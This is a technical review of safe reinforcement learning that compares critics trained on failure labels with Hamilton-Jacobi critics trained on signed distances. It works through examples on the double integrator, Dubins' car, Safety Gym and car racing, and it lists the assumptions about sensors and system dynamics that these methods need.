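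The HJ update also discounts. If the margins shrink steadily on the way to a crash k steps ahead, the crash gets weight γ^k, as it does with failure labels, and the nearer, still positive margins get the rest. In both methods, the designer can raise γ towards 1 to give distant failures more weight, but the network then has to learn a different function in each.

### A jump at the boundary

Chen and colleagues use the double integrator benchmark, which is simple enough to work out by hand. A particle on a line must stay between −1 and 1, and the agent chooses its acceleration within the same range. Suppose the particle is at 0 and moving right at speed v. Under full braking it stops at v²/2, so its safety value is 1 − v²/2 and the boundary between safe and unsafe speeds is v = √2, or about 1.414. The table compares this value with exact label scores, assuming steps of 0.05 s and a policy that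 delays failure as long as possible.

| Speed in the middle | Distance value, no discount | Label score, no discount | Label score, γ = 0.99 | Label score, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.28 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.4 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.45 | −0.05 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| 1.6 | −0.28 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.15 |

Without discounting, the label score jumps from 0 to 1 as the speed crosses 1.414. A particle just over the boundary takes about 28 steps to fail, so the jump shrinks to about 0.75 at γ = 0.99 and to about 0.05 at γ = 0.9. The network can barely represent a large jump, but lowering γ enough to avoid one makes the difference between safe and unsafe states too small to distinguish from the network's errors.

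A neural network trained to reduce squared error tends to smooth a jump into a ramp. States on either side of the jump then get intermediate scores, so the boundary between safe and unsafe depends on the chosen threshold. The ramp's position and width depend on how many samples are nearby. Chen and colleagues found that their SQRL critic for the double integrator captured most of the safe region but was highly sensitive to the threshold.

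The distance value passes through zero continuously, so a small error moves the boundary only a little. If the error is at most 0.05, a distance critic can misclassify the particle only at speeds between about 1.38 and 1.45. A label critic with the same error and the theoretically correct threshold of 0 can misclassify even a particle that is standing still, because the true value of a safe state is exactly 0 and any error in the wrong direction crosses the threshold.

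Distance values can also change abruptly between neighbouring states. A ball resting exactly on top of a ridge stays there, while one placed a millimetre to the side rolls off. If nothing can steer the ball and there is no time limit, these two states have very different values, and a network would have the same trouble fitting them as it has with labels. With continuous motion and a fixed time limit, the value is continuous, although it can still be very steep.

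### What each step contributes

In Srinivasan and colleagues' experiment, the robot's episodes last up to 500 steps. If the robot falls on the last step, the critic receives a single label of 1 and hundreds of zeros. For every other transition, the target is γ times the critic's estimate for the next step, so those transitions provide no new information about danger until the effect of the failure label has propagated back to them.

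Every target in the HJ update includes the measured margin l(x) and cannot exceed it, since (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{l(x), …} is at most l(x). If an untrained critic assigns a value of 5 m to a state half a metre from an obstacle, the next update on that state uses a target of at most half a metre. If a critic trained on failure labels wrongly scores the same state as safe, it keeps doing so until updates propagate a crash label back to that state.

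*Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what can happen without such information. Agents crossed an island in a small grid world, where stepping into the water ended the episode with a penalty. The map changed between episodes. All the agents saw an image of the whole grid, and some also received the number of cells to the nearest water.

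Agents that received the distance learned low values for cells next to the water and high values for cells three steps away, and they reached the goal. Agents without it learned low values everywhere and kept moving back and forth between two or three cells near the start. This is indirect evidence for the HJ update, because the distance was an extra input to an ordinary reward-based learner. But it shows that an agent can fail to learn from penalties which cells are dangerous, even when the picture contains all the information it needs.

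Mani and colleagues also show that a graded signal can come from labels. They used only recorded failures to train a network to predict how many steps remained until failure, and gave the network's output to the agent. In a task where a simulated hand turns a pen, one standard algorithm dropped the pen about 4,800 times during training with this extra input and about 6,700 times without it.

The critic's values also have to guide the actor, which learns by following their slope with respect to the action. When the particle is in the middle at speed 1, it can accelerate or brake for the next 0.05 s without danger, so an exact label critic scores both actions 0 and the actor has no slope to follow. The undiscounted distance score is 0.50 for full braking and 0.40 for full acceleration, so the actor can learn to brake before it has to. An HJ critic can also be flat in states where no later margin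 will be smaller than the present one, but several actions are equally good there.

Chen and colleagues checked the slope of their HJ critic against the known solution of the double integrator. Inside the safe set, the slope consistently pointed to the correct acceleration. Outside it, the critic had not learned the values, because episodes ended at failure and left too little data there.

The penalty that CSC adds can also give label critics poor slopes. Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safe But Not Sorry* that it often inflates or flattens the predicted costs and so weakens the signal to the actor. In a simulated car task with several hazards, they compared the slopes of the critics' cost maps with the true slopes. The mean squared error was 0.58 for a standard critic and 1.95 for a conservative one, though the conservative critic's error varied a lot between runs. However,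 the conservative critic separated safe from unsafe regions slightly better on average.

The same experiment also suggests that a critic can learn good slopes without distances. Bethell and colleagues kept the usual cost-based update and applied the conservative penalty mainly where the critic was uncertain and predicted high costs. They also corrected the most uncertain predictions using nearby confident ones. With these changes, the slope error fell to 0.10. So at least part of the weakness of label critics comes from how people have trained them.

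### Does the agent still have to fail?

A stronger claim for distances is that the agent no longer needs to experience failure. Chen and colleagues suggest that learning from distance measurements may be more practical than learning from collisions, especially since many cars already have suitable sensors. Learning from labels requires examples of failure, because if every label is 0, a score of 0 everywhere fits the data perfectly. Bharadhwaj and colleagues accept that an agent learning online from labels must fail a few times. Srinivasan and colleagues let the agent fail in a practice environment, while Recovery RL starts from recorded examples of violations.

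Learning from distances still requires examples of failure, because a critic trained only on positive margins rates no state as unsafe. If the smallest margin in the stored data is m, scores that start at m never fall below it, and any other starting scores lead to the same solution.

If a drone has never flown closer than 30 cm to a wall, its critic learns to rate every recorded action as safe by at least 30 cm. The network may output negative values for states outside the data, but no measurements support these extrapolations. Chen and colleagues' racing experiments don't show whether such extrapolations are reliable, because their cars started with untrained networks and an episode ended whenever a car left the track.

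Distances let the critic learn from near misses. Suppose the designer treats a state as unsafe when its value is below some positive threshold ε. If we subtract ε from every margin, the HJ update gives exactly the old values minus ε, at any γ, so using this threshold is the same as enlarging the failure set to include every state with a margin below ε. If the drone has sometimes come within 40 cm of a wall and ε is 50 cm, those flights count as failures. Even if the drone has never hit anything, the critic can then learn which earlier actions made these failures unavoidable.

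A threshold can also rule out safe states. A gap 90 cm wide leaves at most 45 cm on each side, so with ε = 50 cm the critic classifies the whole gap as unsafe, even if the drone could fly through it easily. The agent also still has to come dangerously close to failure, because a threshold below the smallest recorded margin has no effect. Labeling near misses as failures could give a label critic much the same result, but the designer would have to decide what counts as a near miss before training. With distances, the designer can change the threshold later without retraining.

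### The case for labels

Srinivasan and colleagues argue that people can easily recognise that a robot has fallen or dropped something, while a formal description of the states to avoid is hard to write and may bias the learner. It is also convenient to set a limit on the probability of failure. In one of their tasks, an agent with noisy movements had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits. It walked around the pits when the limit was 0.05 and took the narrow bridge between them when the limit was 0.2. In HJ theory, safety is absolute, and there is no limit to adjust for tolerated risk.

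Labels also have theoretical support, though many researchers regard the most common way to use them as a rule of thumb. This method subtracts a large penalty from the reward when the agent fails. Massiani and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions about the system, there is always a finite penalty that makes the resulting value function both safe and optimal for the task, and that any larger penalty also works.

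A rough calculation explains why a finite penalty can be enough. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and an agent that leaves the safe set fails within K steps. Its discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ) minus γ^K times the penalty if it leaves, and at least 0 if it stays. Staying therefore gives the higher total once the penalty exceeds 1/((1 − γ)γ^K). At γ = 0.9, this threshold is about 190 for K = 28, but about 376,000 for K = 100. It grows so large because γ^K shrinks the effect of distant failures, which also makes them hard for a label critic to detect. Raising γ to 0.99 lowers the threshold for K = 100 to 273.

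Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that an arbitrarily large penalty can cause poor exploration or numerical trouble, and they leave approximation errors aside. The agents that moved back and forth between a few cells on Mani and colleagues' island may be an example of poor exploration. The theorem is a strong argument against the claim that labels are insufficient in principle, but a weaker one against the claim that they are hard to learn from.

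Castellano and colleagues deal with the learning problem more directly. They object that discounting makes a critic inaccurate, and that designers then have to add conservative thresholds, with no simple rule connecting the threshold to γ. Their binary critic b has no discount and takes only the values 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe:

b(x,u) = C(x) + (1 − C(x)) min over u′ of b(x′,u′)

An action is unsafe if the agent has already failed or if every action in the next state is unsafe. A failure 500 steps away counts as much as one on the next step.

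Like the undiscounted distance equation, this one is not a contraction and has several solutions. One is useless because it labels every state unsafe. Castellano and colleagues prove that every other solution describes a region where the agent can stay forever without failing, and which it can't enter from outside. Such a solution may still leave out safe states. For example, if a robot could stay safe in either of two rooms with no door between them, a critic that labels one room entirely unsafe would also satisfy the equation. The false solutions of the undiscounted distance equation also underestimate safety, because they are always too low.

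Castellano and colleagues add examples of known safe states, such as a pendulum close to upright, to keep the network from learning the useless solution. They train the network as a classifier with a fixed cut-off of ½ until its predictions satisfy the equation on all the stored transitions. The jump at the boundary is less of a problem for a classifier, which is meant to separate two classes, than for a critic that predicts a number. However, the theorem applies to exact solutions over all states, and training can only check the transitions the agent has seen. The method also assumes deterministic motion and a small set of actions, and its two values can't rank one safe action above another. Still, in a pendulum test, the binary critic led to fewer failures during training than an HJ critic that received the distances.

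## What have comparisons of the two signals found?

In the most direct comparison of the two signals, Chen and colleagues found that a critic that learned from distances performed clearly better than one that learned from labels, though the conditions may have favoured it. They made the comparison while developing SAGE, a system for racing cars that pairs a driving policy with an HJ safety critic. Their result conflicts with the pendulum test, in which a label critic outperformed an HJ critic.

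### A test with known answers

Chen and colleagues used two small problems with exact solutions, so they could check every critic against them. In the double integrator, the particle has to stay between −1 and 1. Dubins' car drives at a constant speed of 1 and controls only its turning rate, which can be up to 1 in either direction. It has to reach a circle of radius 1 around the origin, whatever its heading.

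All the critics learned from the same transitions, collected with a random policy. Each target needs an action for the next state x′, and Chen and colleagues used the best action, u*, from the exact solution. The HJ target was therefore (1 − γ) l(x) + γ min{l(x), Q(x′,u*)}. The networks were small, with two layers of 16 units for the particle and layers of 64, 64 and 32 units for the car. Training took 25,000 updates for the particle and 50,000 for the car. The researchers scored the critics on a mesh of states after every 1,000 updates and repeated the whole experiment with five random seeds.

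Chen and colleagues compared the HJ critic with two critics that learned from failure labels. One used SQRL's update, and the other added CSC's conservative penalty. The researchers tuned both and reported the best results for each. For SQRL, they tried discount factors of 0.7 (the original value) and 0.9, and 0.9 worked better. For CSC, they kept the original discount factor of 0.99 and tried penalty weights of 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 5, of which 0.01 worked best. For both, they also tried two speeds for updating the slow-moving copy of the network that supplies the targets.

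Both searches found their best values at the edge of the range tested. SQRL might have done better with a discount factor above 0.9, which would have carried the effect of failures back to earlier states, and CSC did best with almost no penalty. The label critics kept the learning rates from their original papers, 0.0003 and 0.0002, while the general setting in the experiment was 0.001. If the HJ critic used that setting, each of its updates changed the network more, which could matter when every critic gets the same number of updates.

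### AUROC

SQRL's results depended heavily on the cut-off between safe and unsafe scores, so Chen and colleagues reported the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require a cut-off.

The curve plots the share of unsafe states that the critic flags against the share of safe states that it flags by mistake, at every possible cut-off. The area under the curve equals the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe state gets a more dangerous score than a randomly chosen safe one. The area is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

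Suppose a label critic gives three safe states the scores 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20, and two unsafe states the scores 0.15 and 0.40. The unsafe state scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a safe and an unsafe state, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. With the theoretical cut-off of 0, the critic would classify all five states as unsafe.

AUROC is a lenient test for label critics because it measures only how well they rank states. A safety filter has to use one particular cut-off, and a critic can have a high AUROC even if nobody could find the right cut-off without already knowing which states are safe. A critic can also have a high AUROC while making dangerous errors. If it rates 1% of the unsafe states as safer than every safe state and ranks everything else perfectly, its AUROC is still 0.99.

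### What the test found

The HJ critic's AUROC was close to 1 on both tasks and varied very little between seeds. SQRL did reasonably well on the double integrator but not on Dubins' car, and CSC consistently did worse than SQRL. A random policy behaves very differently from the best controller. CSC's penalty is a correction for this kind of mismatch, but the HJ critic did well without one.

SQRL performed most clearly worse than the HJ critic on Dubins' car. That task is less relevant because the car has to reach a goal, which depends on the best moment of a path, whereas avoiding an obstacle depends on the worst. With unlimited time, the car could turn round and reach the circle from anywhere, so the boundary in this task must come from a time limit or discounting. On the double integrator, the only avoidance task, SQRL came closer to the HJ critic.

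Each critic also only had to evaluate the best controller, which removed the errors that an imperfect actor normally introduces, and the problems had only two or three state variables. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their claim to the learning rules, which they compared on the same samples. They did not compare the rest of SQRL and CSC.

### SAGE in Safety Gym and on a race track

The complete SAGE system has to learn its safety actions. It uses one actor-critic pair for the task and another for safety, and the safety actor takes over when the safety critic's score for the proposed action is too low.

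Chen and colleagues first tested SAGE in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks in which a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. The layout changed each episode. They compared SAGE with three standard algorithms. PPO only maximises reward. PPO-Lagrangian also penalises violations, with a weight that adjusts during training. CPO restricts each policy update to keep expected violations within a limit.

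Averaged over five runs, SAGE had significantly fewer violations than the other methods, and the number fell during training, but it performed worse on the task. Chen and colleagues attribute the weaker task performance to the absolute standard of safety in HJ theory. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian allow a certain number of violations, and some agents drove through hazards to reach the goal faster. Chen and colleagues conclude that SAGE's remaining violations came from errors in the neural network's approximation.

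All the agents received lidar readings, which measure distances to nearby objects, so access to these readings does not explain SAGE's advantage. Only SAGE used the distances in its training targets, but it was also the only agent with a separate safety actor and a filter, and these might have reduced violations even with a label critic.

The racing experiments compared a learned HJ critic with one calculated from a model. Three agents drove a simulated car on a copy of the 3.8 km Thruxton Circuit in the UK, and an episode ended early if the car left the track, hit something or stopped making progress. The first agent, SAC, was an ordinary reinforcement learner with no filter. The second combined SAC with a static safety controller, which used HJ values computed in advance from a simplified car model. The third, SAGE, learned about safety from the car's camera and speed. Only the static controller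 received the car's exact position and heading.

At the start of training, the agent with the static controller completed close to 80% of a lap, compared with just over 5% for the unfiltered agent. However, it drove at less than 10 km/h because the controller braked hard whenever the car became less safe. As the agent learned to drive faster without triggering the controller, it completed less of the lap. The simplified model leaves out skidding, so when the controller intervened at speed, braking fully while steering towards the centre line made the car lose traction and spin.

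SAGE completed the most of a lap among the learning agents, but the results varied widely between runs.

| Agent | Share of lap completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| SAC, no filter | 62% ± 39 | 48 km/h |
| SAC with static controller, 4.2 m safety margin | 49% ± 42 | 34 km/h |
| SAC with static controller, 3 m safety margin | 26% ± 11 | 50 km/h |
| SAGE, 3 m safety margin | 80% ± 23 | 53 km/h |

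A conventional controller that plans ahead with a model of the car finished every lap, at 45 km/h. SAGE's advantage over the static controller suggests that learning from the car's actual behaviour can be better than using a wrong model. But both safety controllers used distances and no agent had a label critic, so we can't tell from the racing results which signal is better.

### Signal or update?

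The direct test changed both the signal and the update. The HJ critic learned from distances and took a minimum over the path, while the critics it was compared with learned from labels and took a sum. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the HJ update used more information. To separate the two effects, we need results for all four combinations of signal and update.

The papers on four later methods may contain such results. Reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL; Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) maximises reward while keeping the worst violation on the path at zero wherever possible. FISOR (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same formulation but learns from a fixed dataset. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues) introduced RESPO, which combines a sum of costs with an estimate of the probability of failure. *Safe Score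 Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) combined an HJ critic with a diffusion policy, which produces actions by gradually removing noise from random ones and can represent several distinct options, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right.

The table's first column includes costs that measure how severe a violation is, as long as they are zero outside the failure set, because such costs give no warning before failure.

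| | Label, or cost that is zero outside the failure set | Distance measured before failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sum over the path | SQRL, CSC, RESPO's cost critic | empty |
| Minimum over the path | RESPO's failure estimate, RCRL in the RESPO experiments | SAGE, Safe Score Matching, RCRL in the Safe Score Matching control tasks |

RCRL appears twice because its formula accepts any signal that marks violations, and later researchers have run it with different ones. FISOR belongs in the bottom row for the same reason, in the left column if it uses a binary margin and in the right column if it uses a measured distance.

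The two cells on the left give nearly the same critic. Suppose the HJ update uses failure labels as margins, so that l(x) is −1 in a failed state and 0 everywhere else. In a state that has not failed, the update gives γ times the value of the next state, because no value is above 0. In a failed state, it gives −1. SQRL's update gives γ times the next score in the first case and 1 in the second, so the HJ critic is SQRL's critic with the sign reversed, for any γ. If the margins are +1 and −1 instead, the HJ critic is 1 − 2Q, where Q is SQRL's score, which leaves the ranking of the states and the AUROC unchanged.

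If Chen and colleagues had trained their HJ critic on labels instead of distances, it would have been the same as their SQRL critic, apart from the training settings. The gap between the two must therefore come from the distances or those settings. Taking a minimum instead of a sum can't explain the gap by itself, because both give the same result with labels. It is not known whether distances would help as much with a different update.

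### When failure does not end the episode

For labels, the sum and the minimum differ if the agent can continue after failing. In Safety Gym, for example, a robot can drive through a hazard and continue, and each step inside adds to the cost. Ganai and colleagues describe costs with a function that is zero outside the failure set and positive inside it, with larger values for worse violations. RCRL's value is the largest cost on the path, which corresponds to the minimum margin with the sign reversed. RESPO's cost critic uses the discounted sum. Both are zero exactly when the path contains no violation.

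Once a violation is unavoidable, the two updates encourage different behaviour. Suppose one path has costs of 3, 1, 1 and 1, and another has costs of 3, 0, 0 and 0. RCRL gives both paths the same value because the largest cost on each is 3. A sum-based critic without discounting favours the second path, whose costs total 3 rather than 6. Ganai and colleagues argue that the maximum gives a weak training signal because the agent can reduce many smaller violations without changing the value.

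One ablation of RESPO changed only the update, keeping the failure estimate but replacing the summed cost with the maximum. On a ball-rolling task, a drone task and two Safety Gym tasks, the modified version incurred very high costs. Among the results for these four methods, this is the only ablation that separates the effect of the signal from that of the update, and the sum performed better.

However, Ganai and colleagues measured success by total cost, which the summed critic learns to reduce. The signal also didn't indicate that a violation was approaching, so the experiment can't show how the two updates would use distances. The same limitation applies to their main comparisons. For example, neither RCRL nor RESPO learned from distances in a task where a robot has to press buttons among moving obstacles. RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO in that task but had more than three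 times as many violations.

Ganai and colleagues also compared RCRL and RESPO on a double integrator with a binary cost, 1 outside a square region of positions and speeds and 0 inside. The agents started inside the square but in states where leaving it was unavoidable. RCRL learned a value at or near 1 for all these states, so it had almost no basis for choosing between actions, and its agent failed to get back to safety. RESPO's agent got back because every step outside the square added to its expected cost. RCRL's values were nearly flat across these unsafe states, which is the same problem that label critics have. A cost that measured how far the agent was outside the square would have distinguished paths that go far outside from paths that stay near the edge.

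RESPO's failure estimate is a label critic too. Its equation, p(x) = max{C(x), γ p(x′)}, where C is the failure label, gives the same target as SQRL's update. RESPO uses the estimate to balance earning reward against reducing cost in each state, including in systems with random outcomes.

The undiscounted binary critic from the pendulum test also belongs in the lower left cell. It learned as a classifier and from examples of known safe states, so it too differed from the HJ critic in more than the signal.

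### Methods that combine distances with the minimum

Li and colleagues used signed margins in three simulated control tasks. In the simplest, a drone had to follow a circular path within a narrow band of altitude, and the margin was the distance to the nearest limit. The hardest used a model that describes an F-16 with 16 quantities, and its margin combined limits on altitude, sideways position, roll rate and three angles of flight. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance* uses a similar margin for cars, which combines the gap to an obstacle with a measure of the car's stability. A car that is about to spin can therefore have a low margin even with nothing nearby.

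Li and colleagues tested the critics by having each method classify starting states as safe or unsafe, then running that method's own policy from those states to see whether it violated a limit. On the F-16 task and a second drone task, Safe Score Matching had the highest precision, meaning that the states it classified as safe were the most likely to be safe. CAL, which only limits the expected total cost, misclassified the most unsafe states as safe on all three tasks. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' results, but CAL also uses a different kind of policy and allows some violations by design.

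The result was different on the altitude-band task, where RESPO, which estimates failure from labels, had higher precision than Safe Score Matching and also classified more states as safe. It did so even though the circular path repeatedly takes the drone close to its limits, where distances should help most. However, RESPO had the advantage of training on substantially more simulator steps than RCRL's algorithm and Safe Score Matching. A classification can also count as wrong because the policy failed in a state that a better policy would have survived.

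Li and colleagues ran two more tasks in which simulated animals had to stay below a speed limit. For the running animal, HalfCheetah, they gave every violation the same value of 0.5, however large it was, so the signal measured the distance to the limit when the animal was safe but only labelled violations. For Swimmer, they kept the full margin. Averaged over five runs of each task, Safe Score Matching exceeded the limit on 0.0 out of 1,000 steps for HalfCheetah and 0.5 for Swimmer. The two tasks differ in many other ways, so we can't tell what effect the constant value had.

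RCRL's algorithm averaged 392 violations per episode on HalfCheetah. In two of the five runs, the weight it put on safety fell to about zero, and the agent then broke the limit at almost every step. Violation counts can thus depend more on how a method trains its policy than on its critic. Li and colleagues' ablations vary how the method searches for safe actions, the strength of the guidance and the type of policy, but none replaces the distances with labels or the minimum with a sum.

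### The empty cell

None of these experiments tests a critic that sums distances measured before failure. The obvious version, a plain discounted sum, can rank a crash above a safe path. For example, if a robot stays 10 m from an obstacle for ten steps and then crashes, ending the episode with a margin of −1, its discounted sum with γ = 0.9 is about 65. A robot that stays 1 m from the obstacle forever has a sum of only 10.

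A fairer comparison would test the HJ critic against one that adds up penalties for being too close to an obstacle, for example the amount by which the robot's distance falls below 1 m. That critic would also receive a signal before failure, but it would use the standard update. It could still penalise a robot for passing safely through a narrow gap, which the HJ critic would rate as safe.

Testing this on the double integrator would take little compute, because the networks are tiny, and its safe set is known. The two label conditions are the same when failure ends the episode, so three critics would be enough: one with labels, one with summed penalties for closeness to failure and one with the HJ update. All three would need the same transitions, the same learning rate and an equally thorough search over discount factors. If the summed-penalty critic matched the HJ critic, the benefit would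 come from the early warning rather than from the minimum in the HJ update.

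## What must be true of the distance signal and the system?

A simulator can supply an exact distance at every step. On a real machine, the distance may be wrong, missing, or for the wrong part of the vehicle, and the same action can have different results. The table lists each assumption and the step of the method that uses it.

| Assumption | Step that uses it |
|---|---|
| The margin is negative exactly in the failure set | Reading the sign of V as safe or unsafe |
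| The margin covers every kind of failure | Reading the sign of V as safe or unsafe |
| The margin is bounded | The contraction proof |
| The margin and the motion change gradually from state to state | The continuity of V, and safety between time steps |
| Every stored transition includes the margin | Computing the target |
| The state holds everything that affects the future | Letting V(x′) stand for all that follows x′ |
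| The actions are bounded | Taking the maximum over u |
| The motion is deterministic, or any disturbance is bounded | Treating V(x′) as one number, or taking its minimum over d |
| The data cover both sides of the boundary | Fitting the network |
| The actor is close to the best policy | Replacing the maximum over u with the actor's action |

The contraction proof assumes only that the margin is bounded. If another assumption fails, training can still converge, but to the wrong values, and the training error may look normal.

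### A distance with the right sign

In a deterministic problem without discounting, the safe set depends only on where the margin is negative, so an error in the margin's sign can move the boundary. Suppose the braking car, with a deceleration of 5 m/s², is 10 m from a glass wall that its laser scanner doesn't detect. The scanner measures 20 m to a brick wall behind the glass. The critic learns 20 − v²/10 instead of 10 − v²/10, which raises the highest speed classified as safe from 10 m/s to 14.1 m/s. At 12 m/s, the car hits the glass even though the critic predicts that it will stop with 5.6 m left.

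The crash doesn't correct the error, because the episode ends at the glass and the target for the last state is the recorded margin of 10 m. The designer can add a contact sensor and record a margin of −1 m whenever it triggers, which moves the undiscounted boundary back to 10 m/s. But the value then jumps from 10 m for a car that can just stop at the glass to −1 m for a slightly faster one, and the critic has to fit that jump, as a label critic does.

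Random sensor errors make the critic's values too low, even if the readings are right on average. Suppose a parked car is 1 m from a wall and each reading is equally likely to be 0.5 m or 1.5 m. The update takes the smaller of the reading and the current estimate, so a high reading can't raise the value back up after a low one reduces it. Repeated undiscounted updates therefore lower the value to 0.5 m, the lowest reading the sensor can give.

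A distance can also be accurate but measured from the wrong point. Chen and colleagues computed the safety values for their racing car from its rear axle and ignored the size of the body. If the front bumper is 3 m ahead of the axle and the car drives straight at a wall, every margin and every value is 3 m too high. With the bumper 10 m from the wall, a car at 11 m/s has a true value of −2.1 m but a learned value of 0.9 m.

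Chen and colleagues compensated by raising the safety threshold ε to the car's length, 3 m, which they call a rough engineering estimate. This is right for a head-on approach but too strict for a car driving parallel to the edge. If the car is 2 m wide and the centre of its axle is 2.5 m from the edge, the body has 1.5 m of clearance, but the value can't exceed 2.5 m. That is below the threshold, so the car counts as unsafe. Measuring distance from the outline of the body avoids this problem. In Safety Gym they used a threshold of 0.25, mainly to account for hazards with a radius of 0.2.

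The same threshold may also have to allow for errors in the model. Chen and colleagues chose the threshold for their precomputed safety controller by testing it with a driver that acted at random. On its own, the random driver completed 0.5% of a lap. With the controller and a threshold of at least 4.2 m, it completed over 80%, but with 3 m it did far worse. Since 3 m already covered the length of the car, the extra 1.2 m probably made up for the simplified car model.

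### Every kind of failure

If a machine can fail in several ways, the margin has to be the smallest of the separate margins. A critic trained only on the distance to the edge of the road does not penalize a spin on a wide track unless the spin takes the car off the road.

The separate margins may have different units. A robot might have to stay away from walls and keep its motor below 80 °C, so its margin is the lower of a distance in metres and a number of degrees. The units don't affect the margin's sign, so they don't change the safe set in a deterministic, undiscounted problem. They do affect the size of the value, so designers usually divide each margin by a typical size before taking the lower one.

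Adding too many requirements can make a task impossible. Ganai and colleagues tested RESPO on two drones that had to pass through a tunnel one at a time. The drones had to avoid the walls and stay more than 0.5 m apart, but also within 0.8 m of each other for communication. RESPO treated the communication requirement as a soft constraint, and the drones broke it mid-flight, while one waited for the other. If a designer combined all three requirements into one margin, a safety filter would probably keep both drones out of the tunnel, because they could meet all three by hovering outside.

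### A bounded margin that changes gradually

The contraction proof compares two estimates by their largest difference, D, so D has to be finite. Otherwise, false solutions reappear. Suppose a robot rolls forward along an endless corridor and the margin is 1 m at every step, so the true value is 1 m everywhere. With γ = 0.9, the values 1 − (1/0.9)^n at step n also satisfy the HJ equation. They start at 0, fall to about −0.11 after one step and −1.87 after ten, and keep falling without limit. The uniqueness theorem excludes this false solution only because the theorem is restricted to bounded functions.

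Capping the margin, for example at the sensor's maximum range, is an easy way to bound it. This keeps the sign of every margin, so it leaves the undiscounted safe set unchanged.

The usual condition on gradual change is Lipschitz continuity, which means that for some constant L, moving the state by any amount changes the margin by at most L times that amount. Signed distance satisfies this with L = 1, because moving one metre changes the distance to an obstacle by at most one metre. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* assumes that the motion is also Lipschitz, with constant K, and derives a limit on how steep the value can be. Under the same actions, the distance between two paths grows by at most a factor of e^(Kt) in t seconds. Over a horizon of T seconds, the undiscounted value therefore changes by at most L·e^(KT) times the difference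 between the starting states.

This guarantees continuity but may not help a network much. For K = 2 per second and T = 3 seconds, the factor is about 400, so a 1 cm difference at the start could change the value by 4 m. If the margin jumps, as when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, the change in value has no such limit.

Gradual change also matters between time steps, when the learner doesn't check the margin. A car at 12 m/s with steps of half a second moves 6 m at a time and could pass through a thin post without the learner ever recording a negative margin. Every point on its path is within 3 m of one of the two recorded positions, so requiring a margin above 3 m at each step would rule this out. With steps of 0.02 s, a margin above 12 cm would be enough. The numerical method in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator* handles this by simulating smaller steps within each update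 and taking the smallest discounted margin among them.

### A margin for every transition

Every target contains l(x), so the learner can't use a transition that lacks it. Some sensors report their maximum range when they receive no echo, which turns a missing reading into the largest possible margin. Discarding these transitions is safer but leaves gaps in the data, often in the conditions that disturb the sensor, such as spray or glare.

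The agent needs the margin only during training. Afterwards, it can compute its safety scores from the state alone. If no sensor measures the margin, a network can learn to estimate it from images.

### A state that predicts the future

The update uses V(x′) to represent everything that happens after x′. This works only if x′ contains everything that affects the future. In their survey, Ganai and colleagues state this as an assumption of full observability.

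Suppose a critic for the braking car receives the distance to the wall but not the speed. At 10 m, the true value is 3.6 m for a car at 8 m/s and −4.4 m for one at 12 m/s. If 70% of the recorded cars are slow and 30% are fast, a network fitted to these true values minimises its squared error by giving every car at 10 m a value of 0.7 × 3.6 + 0.3 × (−4.4) = 1.2 m. The fast cars then count as safe. If enough of the recorded cars were fast, the slow ones would count as unsafe.

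Chen and colleagues gave their racing car a camera image of 192 × 144 pixels and its speed, which an encoder reduced to 40 numbers. A single image doesn't show how fast a car is turning or whether its tyres are slipping, so the critic may have had to average over these possibilities. Developers often supply several successive images to show the motion.

A sensor's limited range can also leave out obstacles that affect safety. If the braking car can detect obstacles only within 3 m, it can stop in time only at speeds up to 5.5 m/s. At higher speeds, its safety depends on obstacles that it can't yet detect.

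*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator* also assumes that the target set and the laws of motion don't change over time. If obstacles move, the state has to include their positions and velocities, and if the brakes fade as they heat up, it has to include their temperature. Otherwise, the stored transitions mix results from different systems, and the critic learns an average of those results.

### Bounded actions

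The theory requires the set of possible actions to be bounded and to include its limits, so that a best action exists. Limits on the actions also make some states unsafe before failure. If the braking car's deceleration a had no limit, the term v²/(2a) in its value could be made as small as we like, so the value would approach the distance to the wall and every car that hadn't hit the wall yet would be safe.

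In SAGE, a function bounded between −1 and 1 keeps the actor's outputs within their limits. The limits used in training must also match those of the real machine. Suppose the simulated brakes slow the car at 5 m/s² and the real ones at only 4 m/s². For a car 10 m from the wall and moving at 9.5 m/s, the critic gives a value of about 1 m, but the real car needs 11.3 m to stop.

### When the next state is random

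Suppose an agent is in a state with margin 5. With probability 0.9, the next state has margin 1 and is permanently safe. With probability 0.1, the agent fails and the next margin is −1. A learner that minimises squared error over many such transitions learns the average of their targets. Without discounting, that average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is positive, so the state is classified as safe.

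If the safe margin is 0.05 instead of 1, the average is 0.9 × 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.055, which counts as unsafe even though the risk of failure hasn't changed. Before discounting, a critic that estimates failure probability gives 0.1 in both cases.

| Margin if safe | Margin if failed | Averaged value | Reads as | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 0.8 | safe | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | −1 | −0.055 | unsafe | 0.1 |
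| 1 | −0.01 | 0.899 | safe | 0.1 |
| 1 | −100 | −9.1 | unsafe | 0.1 |

In the third row, the episode ends at first contact, when the agent has barely entered the failure set, so the averaged value can stay positive until the probability of failure exceeds 99%. In the last row, the designer has assigned a large negative margin to failure, and the value turns negative once the probability exceeds about 1%. The scale of the negative margins relative to the positive ones therefore sets a tolerance for risk, whether or not the designer intended it.

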